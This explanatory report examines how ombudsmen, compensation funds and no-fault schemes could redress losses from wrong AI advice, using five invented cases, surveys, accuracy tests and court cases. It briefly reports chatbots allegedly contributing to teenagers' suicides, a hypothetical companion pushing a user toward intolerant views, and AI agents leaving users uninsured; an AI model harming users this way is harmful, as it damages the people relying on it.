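# Ombudsmen and compensation schemes as redress for harm from AI advice

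## Three kinds of redress scheme and five test cases

People now ask general-purpose AI assistants about tax, employment rights and physical symptoms. These assistants are chatbots and agents, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions on any subject and were not built for one regulated service. Some of their answers are wrong, and some of the people who act on them lose money or come to harm. Long before chatbots, governments set up ombudsmen, compensation funds and no-fault injury schemes to deal with comparable problems caused by bad financial advice, collapsed firms and ordinary accidents.

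All of these bodies provide redress, which means putting right a person's loss, usually by paying money. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) also includes rehabilitation and guarantees that the wrong will not happen again among the possible forms of redress. Here the term mostly means money, since most losses from bad advice are financial.

Regulation tries to prevent harm. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets requirements that high-risk systems must meet before they go on the market. Redress deals with the harm that happens anyway. It also differs from punishment, which is aimed at the offender. A £10 million fine on an AI company may be deserved, but it doesn't repay a user who lost £18,000. Pi and Proctor support collecting reports of AI incidents but regard it as inadequate by itself, because it doesn't compensate anyone either.

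Without a scheme, the injured person has to rely on the courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, issued one on liability for AI harms. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the risk of harm that arises without anyone's fault typically "lies where it falls", meaning the injured person bears the loss, unless a contract provides otherwise. If someone was at fault, the injured person can sue, but has to afford the case, prove the fault and find a defendant with money. Each kind of scheme removes one of these three obstacles.

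### What each scheme is for

An ombudsman is an independent body that decides complaints against firms cheaply, without a court and at no charge to the consumer. Suppose a claim is worth £9,000 and the company disputes it. In court, lawyers and an expert witness could easily cost most of that sum, so a sensible person gives up, and a company that knows this has little reason to settle. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about financial businesses, exists under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* to resolve certain disputes "quickly and with minimum formality". An ombudsman's award is an order against a particular firm, so it may be worth very little if the firm is bankrupt.

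A fund of last resort pays valid claims against a firm that can no longer pay them. The UK's Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) paid £327 million to 32,634 customers of failed firms in 2024/25, an average of about £10,000 each, according to FSCS's *About us* page. Under an early version of the fund's rules, preserved in the PRA Rulebook's *COMP Compensation Sourcebook*, a firm that is still trading and has enough money must meet the claim itself. Because the claimant needs both a valid claim and a failed firm, this type of fund would not help somebody with a complaint against a solvent AI company.

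A no-fault scheme pays for a defined injury without proof that anyone was careless. The claimant must still show what caused the injury unless the scheme's rules presume it. The best-known example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which has covered everyone in the country since 1974 for injuries from accidents, whether at home, at work or on the road. In return, New Zealanders lost the right to sue for damages, which a University of Auckland briefing lists as one of the scheme's defining features. According to the briefing, no other country has adopted the scheme's radical aspects in full.

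No-fault compensation appeals to people in this field because carelessness is hard to prove against the maker of a chatbot. According to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce's view is that a court deciding whether a chatbot's false statement was negligent should look less at the statement itself and more at the human decisions in design, testing and deployment that let it through. A plainly wrong answer is therefore not enough for a user to prove negligence, and the company holds the evidence that would settle the question.

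The three kinds of scheme can work side by side. A client of a British financial adviser can go to the ombudsman while the adviser is in business and may be able to turn to the compensation fund if the adviser collapses. But solving one problem does not solve the others. An insolvent firm still can't pay, however cheaply the complaint was decided, and having enough money in a fund does not settle whether the advice was bad.

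### Providers, levies and losses of money

The provider is the company that offers an AI assistant to the public, whether or not it trained the underlying model. A phone maker that puts its own brand on an assistant running another company's model is the provider of that assistant. The distinction matters because the user has usually dealt with only one of the two companies and may not know the other is involved.

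Schemes raise money from firms mainly through levies and case fees. A levy is a compulsory charge on a group of firms or products to fund a scheme. The financial firms whose customers the UK fund protects pay for both its claims and its running costs, according to the Bank of England's *What is the FSCS and what is the new deposit protection limit?* British financial firms also pay the ombudsman's levy, even in a year when nobody complains about them, as the Financial Ombudsman Service's *How we're governed and funded* explains. A case fee is what a firm pays for each complaint about it that an ombudsman handles. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Case fees* page lists a maximum fee of £680 for these firms and a £2,000 allowance that each firm gets every year before it has to pay. Firms therefore share the cost of a levy whether or not they are careful, and those that attract more complaints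 pay more in case fees.

Pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Farnsworth (2016), in *The Economic Loss Rule*, gives a vanished investment and a lost inheritance as typical examples, and illustrates the American rule with a toaster. Anyone injured when the toaster explodes can sue the seller in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, but a buyer whose toaster only fails to toast has to rely on the contract.

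The stronger reasons for the line are that people can often deal with financial risk in a contract beforehand, and that liability for every financial consequence of a mistake could be unlimited. The line does not reflect a belief that money is unimportant, an attitude Farnsworth calls "mostly nonsense", since a large financial loss can do a person far more damage than a small injury. Neither reason for the line rules out every claim, and clients do recover financial losses from their lawyers and accountants. But the worry about unlimited liability has obvious force for a product that can give the same wrong answer to a very large number of people in one afternoon.

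### Five invented cases

Schemes are hard to judge in the abstract, so the five cases below describe particular people. The cases are invented, but the legal and tax rules that apply to them are real. Everyone in them lives in England and has kept a record of the conversation, so nobody disputes what the assistant's output was.

The pension case concerns a man of 60 with no other income and a pension pot of £120,000. He can withdraw a quarter of the pot tax-free, and the rest counts as income. He asks an AI assistant whether taking the money all at once or over several years affects his tax. The assistant wrongly says it makes no difference, when a large withdrawal in a single year pushes much of the money into a higher tax band. He withdraws the whole pot at once and owes about £23,400. With five equal yearly withdrawals, he would have owed about £5,400 in total. His loss is the £18,000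 of extra tax, not the whole bill, since he would have owed some tax either way. Claims by paying clients against human advisers for this kind of mistake are familiar.

In the deadline case, a woman's employer dismisses her on 20 August 2026. Early in November she asks how long she has to bring a claim in the employment tribunal, and is told six months. The mistake is easy to make because the limit for most claims rose from three months to six in October 2026. But the longer limit applies only where the event behind the claim fell on or after 1 October, according to a union notice to members, CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), so her dismissal came too early. Under the counting method in Acas' *Employment tribunal time limits*, she had three months less a day, until 19 November, to notify Acas, the public body that tries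 to settle workplace disputes before they reach a tribunal. She contacts Acas on 1 December, and the tribunal will not hear her claim. She would have received £9,000 if she had won, but she has lost only the chance of that award, and somebody has to decide how good the chance was.

In the health case, a woman notices flashes of light and a scatter of new dark spots in one eye. She describes them to an assistant and gets the answer that they are a harmless part of getting older. They can be, but they can also be the first sign of a detaching retina, which needs treatment fast. She waits two weeks, by which time the retina has detached, and surgery saves only part of her sight. The assistant did not cause the disease, so her complaint is about the delay, and her claim depends on how much sight she would have kept if she had gone to a hospital on the first day. This is the only one of the five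 cases in which the bad answer led to a bodily injury.

In the agent case, a couple tell an AI agent, an assistant that can take actions as well as produce answers, to move their home insurance to a cheaper company. It cancels the old policy from Friday night and starts the new one on Monday morning. On Sunday a pipe bursts and does £6,000 of damage, and neither insurer has to pay. The agent's mistake cost the couple the insurance money that would have paid for the repairs, so their loss from it is most naturally treated as a pure economic loss, even though the burst pipe physically damaged their home. The couple did not ask for advice and were given no false statement to believe, which could matter a good deal if a scheme covers only "advice".

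The market-loss case tests whether schemes pay out too readily. A man has £25,000 that he will not need for fifteen years. He explains his circumstances fully, and the assistant suggests a low-cost, widely spread share fund, with a clear warning that its value may drop. Four months after he invests, the market has fallen by a fifth and he is down £5,000. The suggestion was sound when he got it, although he is upset and would still have the £5,000 if he had ignored it. A scheme that paid him would be insuring people against the stock market at other people's expense, and it would have no good reason to turn away the next investor.

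Four of the five losses are purely financial, and one of those four should not be compensated. A scheme that pays only for bodily injury could compensate only the woman with the damaged eye. A scheme that pays whenever someone follows an assistant's suggestion and ends up poorer would help the first man with his pension, but it would also pay the disappointed investor.

### Four questions to ask of any scheme

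A scheme has to define who may claim, which providers it covers and which kinds of loss it covers. A person who falls outside any of these limits gets no hearing, however bad the answer was. The people in the five cases all used the assistant themselves, but many real users ask on behalf of a parent or partner, and the person who suffers the loss may never have seen the conversation. Many users have also paid nothing for the service.

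The pension case and the market-loss case are separated mainly by what must be shown. A scheme may require proof that the answer was wrong, that it was produced carelessly, and that there is a link between the answer and the loss. An ombudsman can consider all three informally. A fund of last resort also requires that the firm has failed. A no-fault scheme doesn't require carelessness but does require the link, without which it would amount to general insurance against misfortune.

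Compensation could come from the provider that gave the answer, all providers through a levy, taxpayers, or users through higher prices. The choice affects behaviour as well as fairness, because a company that never pays for its own mistakes has less reason to prevent them. A levy also requires knowing which companies must pay it. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the British fund can levy authorised firms, meaning those with a financial regulator's permission, and can recover an unpaid levy as a debt.

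Redress schemes differ in who decides claims. Under the same Act, the financial regulators appoint the people who run the fund, on terms that must secure their independence from those regulators in running it. A provider could instead set up its own complaints desk, which might well be the quickest way for a user to get money back for small and obvious errors. But the provider would be judging its own mistakes, and a user who disagreed with the result would be left with a court case that was already too expensive to bring.

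## Losses from AI advice and what can be recovered today

In April 2026 the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 British adults with an everyday bank account about how they use AI to deal with money. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, commissioned the survey to inform Sheldon Mills's review of AI in retail finance. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 16% of adults who handle any financial tasks used AI for at least one of them. Most of these users wanted something explained or summarised, but 61% also used AI to suggest what they should do.

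Use is much heavier for some products than others. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) gives figures for twelve products, six of which are shown in the table. The last column is the previous two multiplied together.

| Product | Adults who shopped for it or used it in the past year | Share of those adults who used AI | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt advice | 2% | 45% | 0.9% |
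| Investments | 10% | 34% | 3.4% |
| Pensions | 5% | 29% | 1.5% |
| Current accounts | 19% | 21% | 4.0% |
| Savings accounts | 32% | 15% | 4.8% |
| Home insurance | 31% | 8% | 2.5% |

The figure for debt advice comes from roughly a hundred people, so it may be less alarming than it looks. Far more users asked about savings accounts, where a wrong answer might cost somebody a little interest. If errors were equally common across all topics, a redress scheme could expect many small claims about everyday products and fewer, larger ones about pensions and debt.

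Many users check what they get. Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% of the people who shopped with AI's help compared its advice with another source, and between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion. (They could give more than one answer.)

Only 26% of all the adults called tools like ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice, but the share was 57% among people who had used AI for their finances. Yonder also asked what somebody could do if investment advice from a general-purpose assistant went wrong. No formal complaints route exists, though the user can still sue. The FCA found that 40% knew this, 21% chose a protection that does not exist and 39% were unsure. People who used AI for their own finances were less likely to be unsure, but 41% of them believed in a protection that does not exist.

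A smaller FCA survey on 24 July 2026 covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering investing. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% expected compensation from the Financial Ombudsman Service or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. Yet 73% knew that AI can get things wrong.

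Estimates of how many people use AI for advice depend on what the survey asks. JD Power, an American data company, found that 40% of 4,000 people had used AI for help with their finances in the previous three months, according to WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* Evidence on law and health is more limited. The consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 British adults in September 2025; 19% said they always or often relied on AI for medical advice, and 12% for legal advice.

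None of these surveys measured losses, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total. Debt advisers told Mills they had to steer clients back to a safer course after an AI assistant gave them wrong information, but Mills gives no count. Figures are missing partly because there is no complaints route, since an ombudsman would count complaints as it decided them. Some users also never discover the mistake. The man in the pension case, for example, might attribute his £23,400 bill to high taxes rather than to bad advice.

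### How often the answers are wrong

The largest recent test of AI answers to financial questions comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers and so has something to gain from public doubt about chatbots. It put 121 questions about money to 18 models, five times each. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the 17 models still current passed 43% of the time. On hard questions, where several tax rules interact, the pass rate was 12%. Some models passed only 1% of the hard questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). The best performer overall, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, passed 61% of the time. Free models passed 37% of the time and paid ones 51%.

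Saturn failed any answer that left out a single required figure, rule, warning or deadline, and more than half of the failures were omissions of some kind. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated rules 2.3%, which together come to roughly five in every hundred answers, so the headline figure does not mean that most answers contain a falsehood. But an omission can be just as expensive. The man with the pension would lose the same £18,000 if the assistant explained his tax-free quarter correctly but never mentioned the higher tax band.

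Which? ran an easier test in 2026, with 15 common money questions and the free versions of five tools. Its experts gave Google's Gemini the highest marks for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity the lowest, at 58%. These percentages are similar to exam marks, rather than the share of answers that were right. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and two tools quoted rates of capital gains tax that had not applied since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own testing, with web search on, produced different results. An earlier Which? test, in September 2025, used 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights and gave six tools overall scores of 55% to 71%. One question deliberately assumed that a saver could put £25,000 a year into a tax-free ISA, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the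 error and gave advice that could have led the saver to break the rules.

Investment suggestions are harder to judge right or wrong because several answers can be reasonable. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares nine models with 190 professional advisers, who all chose portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. After 20 years, £100,000 would have grown to an estimated £189,100 on the most cautious AI recommendations and £230,700 on the average human ones. A typical 1% annual fee would cut the human figure to £190,300. Whether someone who followed the most cautious AI advice has lost anything therefore depends on whether the alternative was an adviser who charges. Hardly anyone would notice such a loss, whereas the man in the market-loss case notices his £5,000 loss at once but has no good claim to recover it.

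*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models, released between 2023 and 2026, on 65 cases in high-stakes areas of law. The lawyers who read the transcripts found them full of incomplete, misleading and dangerous advice. How much legal advice a model gave appeared to depend on its provider's policy. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025, when the company's written principles for its models treated legal advice as a hazard. Haiku 4.5 gave far less legal advice than Claude Fable 5, released in 2026 after Anthropic had deleted the restriction. A provider that chooses to let its assistant give legal advice may find it harder to argue that no sensible person would rely on that advice.

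The health test closest to the case of the damaged eye examined ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI launched in January 2026 whose advice includes how urgently to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the test the first independent safety evaluation of the service. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues ran 60 clinician-written cases under 16 sets of conditions each and compared the 960 responses with the judgement of three doctors. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overrated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on the cases in between. The 52% figure may not apply to ordinary conversations, because a test's format also affects how many failures it finds, as the title of *Evaluation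 format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) indicates.

In ordinary conversations, users may leave out an important symptom or misread the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned each person to use an AI model or any source they liked. On their own, the models named the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. The percentages are probably out of date because the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, but a provider facing a claim will still want to see exactly what the user typed.

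### What the providers' terms allow

A user who has lost money might start with the provider's contract. In its 2025 terms of use, OpenAI told users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. The American version capped the company's liability at $100 or the past year's payments, whichever was higher. It also required most disputes to go to private arbitration instead of court, unless the user opted out within 30 days. Anthropic's consumer terms that year had a similar cap, based on six months' payments instead of twelve. The companies repeat the warning when critics test their products. Microsoft told Which? in 2026 that it does not intend its AI services to replace professional advice, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT "isn't a substitute for a licensed financial adviser".

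A $100 cap is close to no liability when the loss is £18,000. British users have more protection, because under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and a business cannot use its terms to escape liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A cap would therefore not stop the woman with the damaged eye from claiming. British law also treats an arbitration clause as automatically unfair to a consumer who is claiming £5,000 or less. Of the people in the five cases, only the disappointed investor is claiming so little, and the others would have to persuade a court that the clause was unfair to them.

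Winning that argument removes a barrier and nothing more. Each of them still needs a legal ground for the claim itself.

### Negligent misstatement and the Air Canada chatbot

English law usually gives no compensation for pure economic loss caused by a stranger's carelessness. The main exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. An advertising agency had asked a bank about a customer's finances, received a favourable answer and lost about £17,000 when the customer failed. The judges accepted that a person who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to somebody who relies on it. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

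Disclaimers, such as the warning a company prints under its chat window, work less well against consumers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, who had naturally trusted the survey. The Consumer Rights Act now applies its fairness test to notices of this kind as well as to contracts.

The best-known decision about a chatbot's false statement is Canadian. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, explained on another page of the website, did not allow claims after travel. The airline refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil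 Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims.

The tribunal decided *Moffatt v Air Canada* in February 2024 as an ordinary case of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, and it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer was untrue, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it, because a customer cannot know that one part of a company's website is more trustworthy than another. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded Moffatt CA$650.88 in damages, or CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

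The *Moffatt* decision binds no other court, and its facts were unusually favourable to the claimant. Moffatt was buying a ticket from the airline whose chatbot he used, he asked about the airline's own policy, and the airline could have checked the answer against its own website. A general-purpose assistant answers questions about other people's rules. Its provider warns users not to rely on it, and most of them know that it makes mistakes, so reliance looks less reasonable. In *Moffatt*, the wrong answer was almost enough by itself to prove carelessness, whereas the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks an English court should assess fault mainly by looking at the human decisions behind a chatbot.

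Of the five cases, the pension case is closest to *Moffatt*, with a precise question, a false answer and an easily calculated loss. In England, the outcome would probably depend on whether the provider had taken responsibility for answers about British tax, which no English court appears to have decided. The deadline case has the same difficulty, and the woman must also show how strong her lost claim was. In the health case the loss is a bodily injury, so the special restrictions on economic loss do not apply, but the claimant has to prove what harm prompt treatment would have prevented. Misstatement is a poor fit for the couple's case because they did not rely on any statement by the agent. The investor's claim should fail because he received no false statement.

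The small claims procedure in England and Wales takes most cases worth up to £10,000, so the £9,000 deadline claim and the couple's £6,000 claim are both within the limit. It is fairly simple to use, but even claimants who win normally cannot recover their lawyers' fees.

### Consumer law and free accounts

Someone who pays for an AI assistant can also argue that the provider broke the contract. The Consumer Rights Act requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality and services to be performed with reasonable care and skill. Parliament passed it before anyone sold chatbots of this kind, and it is unclear whether an AI answer counts as digital content, part of a service, or both.

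The couple whose insurance lapsed may have the best claim here, because they asked the agent to do a task and it did it badly. A human broker who left them uninsured for a weekend would have little defence. If a court treats the agent's work as a service, the couple can point to the gap in cover without showing that anyone misled them. The argument is weaker in the pension and deadline cases, because a provider can reply that a product sold with a warning about mistakes can make some and still be of satisfactory quality.

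All of this helps paying customers most. The Act's digital-content rights generally apply only where the consumer has paid for the content or for something that comes with it. Mills found that 11% of AI users paid for an AI tool outside work. The other 89% would have to argue that free use is a contract for a service, and that the provider got something in return, such as their data.

Public enforcement is another possibility. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, and it can order compensation. These powers would suit a case against a provider that advertised its assistant as a qualified tax adviser. They are much less useful when the provider advertised honestly and the assistant gave a wrong answer, and no individual user can compel the authority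 to act.

### Why product liability leaves out most bad advice

Product liability is attractive to claimants because they need to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, not that anyone was careless. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether software on a distant server counts. The Act compensates death, personal injury and damage to private property, so it would not cover the pension, deadline and market-loss cases even if software counted. The couple's home was physically damaged, but the damage was caused by a pipe, not the software.

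The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The previous directive dated from 1985, when products normally left the factory in finished form. Software can injure people just as machinery can, but its maker often keeps control of it after the sale through updates. If a company substantially changes a product after the new rules begin, the law treats the changed version as a new product.

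Information, however, does not count as a product, and the directive's preamble excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books and media files, from strict liability. The reasoning appears in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, because the advice is a service unrelated to the qualities of the printed paper. Otherwise, publishers would be strictly liable for harm to readers who followed inaccurate advice they printed.

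An AI answer does not fall clearly on either side of this line. A provider can argue that it is like the horseradish tip. The woman with the damaged eye can reply that a chatbot's whole function is to produce advice, whereas a newspaper only carries it. On her argument, a chatbot that reliably mistakes an emergency for a harmless sign of age is defective software. Her argument seems stronger, since a car's navigation system also causes harm by giving out information. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

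The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work. A provider could therefore be liable if its agent erased a family's photographs. The directive also covers wages lost because of an injury, but not pure economic loss, which the preamble leaves to each country's own law of contract and fault. The worry about unlimited liability is stronger under a law that does not require proof of fault. If the five cases had arisen in Germany instead of England, the directive could have helped only the woman with the damaged eye.

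In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have done more for the others. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Claimants would still have needed a right to compensation under national law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

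### Four scenarios tested by lawyers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the law firm AWO carried out a similar exercise on UK law with four scenarios. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) summarises it. Smakman is a senior researcher at the Institute, which wants new legislation. In the first scenario, a wellbeing assistant fails to detect that a user's mental health is getting worse. In the second, a personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are not in the user's interest. In the third, an assistant linked to a legal centre gives wrong advice to people with housing or benefits claims. In the fourth, an AI companion gradually pushes a user towards intolerant political views. The lawyers struggled to find an effective route to redress in any of the four.

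Several of the reasons apply directly to the invented cases. UK rules on medical devices cover only software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, so a general-purpose assistant can easily fall outside them. Data protection law entitles a user to general information about how a company processes personal data, but not to an explanation of why the assistant gave a particular answer. The standard of care for developers is unsettled, and a court might not regard a failure to prevent invented answers as a breach. Smakman adds that a user who trusts the assistant is less likely to spot the error, and that this trust can weaken the user's case if the law expected some checking.

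The legal-centre scenario is the most discouraging because an identifiable organisation offers the assistant for exactly this purpose. The woman in the deadline case did not get her answer through any such organisation. The analysis is a reading of the law that no judge has tested, so it does not prove that every claim would fail.

### Lawsuits and bills in the United States

The most prominent American lawsuits concern deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and accepted that the app could be a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed that reasoning. The parents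 of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility, citing breaches of its terms of use among other things.

These cases test whether a chatbot can be a defective product, but the American economic loss rule means they do little for a person who has lost only money. Two lawsuits about false or unlicensed output are closer to the subject of advice. In *Walters v OpenAI* a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that its output could be wrong. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Illinois. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman to reopen a dispute that she and the insurer had already settled. The claimant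 in that case is the user's opponent, so the person harmed by AI advice isn't always the person who asked for it.

Some legislators want to give users a clearer right to damages. California has already done so for companion chatbots. Its law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and lets an injured user claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Its duties concern suicide prevention, protecting children and telling people that they are talking to a machine, so a wrong answer about pension tax would not breach them. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025 proposed a federal product liability claim against AI companies.

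The People-First Model Chatbot Bill, a model bill from three campaign groups, goes further and has reached the legislatures of several states. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which helped to write it, the bill sets standards of liability for injuries from chatbots and requires safeguards to stop them falsely presenting themselves as qualified to give medical, legal or financial advice. More than 70 organisations have endorsed it. EPIC compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails in a crash. Both comparisons involve physical danger, but a wrong answer about tax is more like Farnsworth's toaster, which fails to toast but injures no one.

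A New York bill, S7263, would have made a company pay actual damages when its chatbot gave a substantive answer that only a member of certain licensed professions, such as law or medicine, could lawfully give. Notifying users that they were talking to a machine would not have been enough to avoid liability. The bill was meant for people like the women in the deadline and health cases, though they would have needed to live in New York. It would also have given providers a strong reason to refuse such questions, and users who cannot afford a lawyer or a doctor would then have lost good answers too.

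## How an ombudsman decides complaints and is paid for

Suppose the man with the £120,000 pension had asked a human financial adviser about tax instead of an AI assistant, and the adviser had made the same mistake. If the adviser's firm had the FCA's permission to give advice, the man could take his £18,000 complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service rather than to court. The service has handled disputes like his for 25 years.

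### From complaint to decision

He has to complain first to the adviser's firm, which normally has eight weeks to investigate and send a final response. Most complaints end there. British financial firms receive more than three million complaints a year, while the ombudsman expects 199,000 new cases in 2026/27, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget*. If the firm rejects his complaint, or eight weeks pass without an answer, he can go to the ombudsman free of charge.

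He usually has six months from the final response to do so. A second time limit is six years from the advice or, if later, three years from when he knew or should have known that he had reason to complain. The three-year alternative matters a good deal for pensions, because people can take decades to discover that something went wrong.

Staff then check that the ombudsman can consider the case. The complainant must be a consumer, a small business or one of a few similar groups, and must have dealt with the firm as a customer or in some comparable way. The ombudsman's remit must cover both the firm and the activity. The man with the pension clearly meets these conditions. If he had taken the same advice from a friend, his complaint would fail this check, however bad the advice was.

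Next an investigator asks both sides for evidence, such as the adviser's notes, any recorded calls and the letter recommending the withdrawal. This is often slow. The Financial Ombudsman Service reports in *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) that a complaint takes over three weeks longer on average to reach a first assessment when key information is late or needs chasing, and that staff ask for more information at least ten times in around 500 cases a year. The investigator works mainly from documents, and hearings are rare. The investigator then decides what probably happened and sends both sides a written view with a proposed remedy. Most cases end there because both sides accept it.

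Either side can reject the view and ask for an ombudsman, who looks at the case afresh and makes a final decision. Here the firm would probably have to pay the £18,000 of extra tax with interest, and perhaps a few hundred pounds for the distress. That is far below the maximum award, which since April 2026 has been £455,000 for a firm's acts on or after 1 April 2019 and £205,000 for earlier ones, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. An ombudsman can recommend a larger payment, but the firm does not have to pay the part above the limit.

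If the consumer accepts the ombudsman's decision by the deadline, it binds both him and the firm, and a court will enforce it. If he refuses it or does not reply, it binds neither of them and he can still sue. The firm cannot reject a decision that the consumer has accepted. A consumer therefore risks little by trying the ombudsman first, though it takes some time and the time limit for going to court keeps running.

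A person who accepts an ombudsman's award cannot then sue for losses above the award limit. In *Clark v In Focus Asset Management* (2014), a couple had accepted an award at the limit, which was then £100,000, and tried to sue their adviser for the rest of their loss. The Court of Appeal held that their acceptance had ended the claim.

### A standard wider than the law

Parliament told the ombudsman to decide each complaint by what is, in the ombudsman's opinion, "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". According to the law firm MFMac (2026), the ombudsman takes into account the law, regulators' rules and guidance, codes of practice and, where appropriate, what the ombudsman considers to have been good industry practice.

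An ombudsman takes the law into account but may depart from it if the decision explains why, as the Court of Appeal accepted in *R (Heather Moor & Edgecomb) v Financial Ombudsman Service* (2008). A judge must reject a claim unless the adviser owed a legal duty, broke it and caused the loss.

If the adviser's letter had mentioned the higher tax band on page nine, in a paragraph about something else, a court might spend a day on the legal effect of that paragraph. An ombudsman can simply ask whether it was fair to expect a 60-year-old with no financial training to find it and understand what it meant for him.

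The standard is broad, but the ombudsman must still find that the firm did something wrong before upholding a complaint. If the disappointed investor had bought his share fund on a human adviser's recommendation, with the same clear warning, the ombudsman should reject his complaint, as a court would.

### The argument about rules made after the event

Financial firms have complained for years that such an open test lets the ombudsman invent rules and apply them to the past. The most expensive example is payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover a borrower's repayments during illness or unemployment. Banks sold it to millions of people, many of whom did not need it or could never have claimed on it. The banks argued in court that a seller who had followed the regulator's detailed sales rules could not owe compensation for breaching its broad principles, such as treating customers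 fairly. The High Court rejected the argument in 2011, and firms eventually paid out about £38 billion.

A similar dispute reached the High Court in 2018. Berkeley Burke, a pension company, had followed a customer's instruction to put his pension into an overseas land scheme, which turned out to be a fraud. Although the company had given no advice, the ombudsman decided that it should have checked the scheme and refused the investment, and the court upheld the decision. Berkeley Burke saw this as a new duty, but the ombudsman thought it followed from principles that already bound the company when it accepted the investment.

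An ombudsman's decision can affect many more people than the two sides to the complaint. It sets no precedent, but FCA guidance encourages firms to consider it when handling similar complaints. HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) reports that firms told the FCA that individual decisions can therefore become standards in practice without the consultation a new rule would need. The government broadly agreed and wants to stop the ombudsman acting as a "quasi-regulator".

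Some consumer groups doubted that the problem was serious enough to justify changing the test. They valued the ombudsman's discretion because it lets the decision fit one person's circumstances. A detailed rulebook cannot anticipate those circumstances, so a firm can follow every rule and still sell somebody a useless policy.

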